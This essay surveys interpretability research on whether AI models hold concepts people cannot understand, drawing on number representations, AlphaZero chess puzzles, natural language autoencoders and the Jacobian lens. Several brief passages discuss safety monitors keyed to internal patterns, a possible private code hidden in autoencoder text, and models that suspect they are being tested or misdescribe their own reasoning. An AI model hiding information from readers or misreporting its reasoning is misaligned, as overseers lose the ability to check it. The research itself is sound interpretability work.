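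This evidence supports the narrower claim that, in short sentences, the model encodes the rough size of numerals, mixed with information about how people write them, and makes some use of this when it compares them. The causal evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-7B, where swapping activity between prompts can reverse a comparison. But neither result justifies using a "magnitude" probe to monitor, say, doses in medical conversations without first testing it on such conversations.

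The requirements are harder to apply to a concept like deception, because researchers must first agree on which cases are deceptive and which are only fiction or mistakes.

### The case for explanatory optimism

An alien concept might be one that people haven't learned yet, as many adults haven't learned "exactly seven", or one they could never learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien" only for concepts that people could never understand and that affect the model's behaviour. They conjecture that models have few or no vital alien concepts, and call this the principle of explanatory optimism.

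The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence in a suitable class, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability needs at least the weak form, because researchers can't explain a model to people who can't understand most of what matters in it. They don't define the class or argue that the principle is true.

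The idea draws on the theory of computation, in which any universal computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can likewise explain any other. But simulation isn't enough for understanding. Llama 3 8B does roughly one multiplication for each of its 8 billion parameters to produce a token. Someone who did one multiplication a second without stopping would take about 250 years to work out one token, and might still not understand why the model produced it.

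Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore suppose that people would have concise explanations and tools to help them, so the conjecture depends on whether such explanations exist. There is some reason to think they do, because a network that does well on new cases must have found regularities, which make shorter descriptions possible. For example, the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 all follow from a short rule. But a shorter description isn't always easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a computer file doesn't generally make its contents clearer.

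Number is an encouraging example because anyone who knows what a remainder is can follow the idea of 37 as a set of angles, even though people don't think of it that way. But it isn't a random example, because researchers can only publish explanations of structures they have managed to explain.

The weak form also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variation explained. But the straight line fitted to GPT-J's number vectors explained nearly all of their variation, and using it still gave wrong answers to most sums. A safety researcher could understand nearly all of a model by this measure and still miss the part that determines what it does.

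### Can we count the concepts we can't describe?

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical argument that a model could have far more distinctions than people can describe. They treat a property as a set of internal states. The property "even" would be the set of states in which the model is representing an even number. If there are infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are uncountably many sets of them. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many descriptions, and most properties therefore have none.

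Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. With N states there are 2^N properties. Each property can in principle be described by listing the states that have it, but the list may be far too long to use.

The argument is correct, but it applies just as well to things we understand. There are about 10³⁰¹ ways to divide the whole numbers from 0 to 999 into two groups. There are only about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 letters and spaces, so almost none of those divisions has a description that short. This doesn't show that schoolchildren who use these numbers have concepts they could never explain, because nearly all of the divisions are arbitrary and nobody uses them.

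Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary and that a model represents only a few of them. The infinite version of the argument has a further weakness, because a trained network computes every distinction it uses from its parameters, which are a finite list of numbers. The parameters and a rule for reading the activations together describe the distinction completely, so nothing a network uses can be indescribable in Cantor's sense. That description may run to billions of numbers, however, and we can't tell by counting whether a much shorter one exists.

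### Finding a concept before understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues make a more useful distinction between locating a representation and understanding it. Researchers have located a representation if they can find it reliably, change it and predict what happens. They could do this before knowing what it means, and refer to it by a code name or its coordinates until then.

For example, someone could find the 28 neurons that Llama relies on for addition but not understand them until noticing that their responses repeat at regular intervals.

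To find a concept that people lack, Pierucci and colleagues would look for a stable internal structure that affects behaviour but that human labels keep failing to describe. Those 28 neurons would have passed this test before anyone noticed the repetition. So the test can't distinguish something we could never understand from something we don't understand yet. Pierucci and colleagues recognise that a located representation may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

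Their examples of concepts without human equivalents are all hypothetical. In one, a model has a meaningful state halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A point halfway between two vectors always exists, so the question is whether the model uses it. In another, a pattern makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a certain letter. Such a pattern would be odd but easy to describe.

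Whether a representation counts as understood also depends on the observer's concepts. To someone without a count list, a model's code for "exactly seven" would be a stable pattern that affects the model's answers but matches none of their words. They could learn what it means, but only by learning to count. The fact that people lack a concept today is therefore only weak evidence that they can't learn it.

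Finding a pattern inside a model could help with safety even if nobody understands the pattern. If it has preceded harmful actions, a monitor could raise an alarm when it becomes active. But without knowing what the pattern means, nobody could say whether it would precede harm in a new situation.

### New words for model concepts

If a model's concept doesn't match any of ours, we could give it a new name. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for model concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to models. They assume that model and human concepts differ, even where they seem the same.

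Hewitt and colleagues argue that a familiar label encourages people to see what they expect. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has found. The evidence from number supports this habit. A "magnitude_M" on which 100 and 200 are close because they look alike isn't quite our concept of magnitude, and people who used the plain word might not think to check for such errors.

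Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people can describe any new concept in a longer phrase, because short words are easier to combine. English speakers can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house". These compounds would be clumsy if speakers had to describe a house each time. Number words support this argument. Speakers of Pano languages can improvise "hand and pair" for seven, but it would be hard to build an expression for 7,777 that way.

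Others expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models will remain vulnerable to inputs that fool them but not people, and that superhuman abilities will widen the gap. The second argument is less convincing. A calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers far better than people do, but this doesn't require an unfamiliar concept of multiplication.

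As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model by training only the words' embeddings. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. They also trained a word for what the model treats as a good answer, to learn what kinds of response it favours.

Children can recite "five, six, seven" long before they know what the words mean, so a new word doesn't guarantee understanding. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a new word works best for a concept just beyond what people already understand, which they can reach with some help.

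### What four grandmasters learned

The clearest attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether probes could find human chess concepts in its activations. Hewitt and colleagues note that research of this kind found counterparts of human ideas such as king safety. In *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues instead looked for concepts that people didn't have.

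"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from weaker alternatives. The paper then tested whether another network could learn each concept from example positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. It turned some of the remaining concepts into puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

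Each grandmaster tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to another, and then tried a new set. They saw 36 to 48 puzzles each.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, although they didn't learn one of the concepts. The percentages fit rounds of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and describe the result as a proof of concept.

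All four players studied the solutions, so there was no comparison group. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from a general lesson such as "consider moves that look strange". A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles that used other concepts. If that group had improved as much, the specific concepts would not have been the reason for the improvement.

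The study supports the idea that people can learn some concepts that a machine found first. It doesn't show how many, because the researchers chose concepts that seemed teachable. The 97.6% also doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero is alien to humans. Some of the rejected directions may have been noise, or useful to AlphaZero but not to the other network, and nobody tried to teach the rejected directions to a person.

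Adults who learn to count after growing up without number words face a larger change than the grandmasters did. The grandmasters already shared the board, the rules and most of their strategic ideas with AlphaZero, and studied only a few dozen positions. Someone learning to count has to memorise a list of words and practise pairing them with objects. But afterwards they can apply "seven" to sheep, days and coins, and teach it to a child. Equivalent evidence in chess would be a grandmaster who recognised AlphaZero's concept in ordinary games months later and could explain it to a colleague.

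### Hard proofs and alien ideas

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. If mathematicians struggle to follow these proofs, that doesn't necessarily mean the systems are using concepts that people can't understand, because a proof can be hard to follow for other reasons.

Length is the simplest obstacle to understanding. Suppose a computer verifies that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n up to a million. Its lines include 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Anyone can follow each line, but nobody could read them all, and reading them wouldn't explain why the pattern holds. A drawing can explain it. Three dots added to a single dot make a two-by-two square, five more along two adjacent sides make a three-by-three square, and each later odd number adds the next border. The long check lacks this idea, but it contains no alien concept.

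A mathematician might also follow every step of a proof without seeing why anyone would have thought of it. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Artiles and others on coherent scientific ideas that existing researchers were unlikely to reach. People can understand and test these ideas once someone states them. A surprising construction in an AI's proof would normally be of this kind. In a proof that a computer can check, every term's definition leads back to definitions people chose, so mathematicians can at least learn the rules for using the term.

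A new definition could still group mathematical objects in a way that seems arbitrary even to experts. This would be closer to an alien concept, but early discomfort would be weak evidence for one, since negative numbers once caused the same discomfort and schoolchildren now use them. The evidence would be stronger if experts checked a proof that used the definition, studied its main idea for years, and still couldn't apply that idea to a new problem.

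The proof may also not reveal how the AI found it. Claude describes carrying the 1 when it actually adds in another way, and a system could likewise write a conventional proof after a search that depended on unfamiliar distinctions. A proof's readability therefore doesn't establish whether the concepts used to find it were familiar.

### Turning activations into sentences

Some recent methods describe a model's activations in words without asking researchers to choose a concept first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The better the match, the more information the text must have carried. They measure this as:

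variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average activation would score 0. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

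Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and changed related words too. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, then shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. When the shift was strong enough, the model most often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead. The method worked only about half the time.

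Some details in the descriptions are false. If a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They can't directly check descriptions of what a model privately suspects, such as that it is being tested. But the descriptions mention this suspicion more often when the model is being tested than in ordinary use, as they should if they are informative.

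The method may leave out concepts that are hard to put into words. A score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, which could include details as important as those GPT-J needs for addition. The researchers also scale every activation to the same length, so the descriptions can't capture anything the model encodes in the length alone.

The training could also produce misleading text, because its objective rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the text is true or readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which an odd choice of word carries information that no reader would notice. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then add a penalty during later training. But training on summaries may also encourage the system to mention the sort of thing that belongs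 in a summary.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026, connects activations to words by their effects on the model's later outputs. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that it measures these effects on average across many contexts. If a pattern tends to make the word "spider" more likely later on, the lens labels it "spider", even if the model never writes the word.

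The lens can reveal a step that the model doesn't write down. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, introduces it by asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer, you first have to think of a spider. The open model Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and researchers can use the lens to look for the concept of a spider inside the model.

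The J-space is the researchers' name for the set of representations that the lens finds. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the thoughts that people can describe and use deliberately, rather than the automatic processing that adjusts their posture. Stanislas Dehaene, who studied the Mundurukú number line, helped develop the theory of human consciousness behind this comparison. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache see close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace, but they also discuss the limits of the parallel and propose further tests.

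The lens is designed to find what a model is ready to put into words. It may therefore miss the internal count that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide when to break a line, because that count affects the layout of the text but rarely leads the model to write "forty-two". It could also miss the two paths by which Claude adds, and show only the answer. Pierucci and colleagues also raise the possibility that even if a model tried to report everything about an internal state, there might be no human word for the distinction it makes.

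Researchers can look for what the description leaves out by subtracting the rebuilt activation from the original. They can then put the remainder from one prompt into another and see whether the model's behaviour changes consistently. If it does, the description has missed something the model uses. That could be an ordinary concept, so they would still need to test it against familiar labels before calling it alien.
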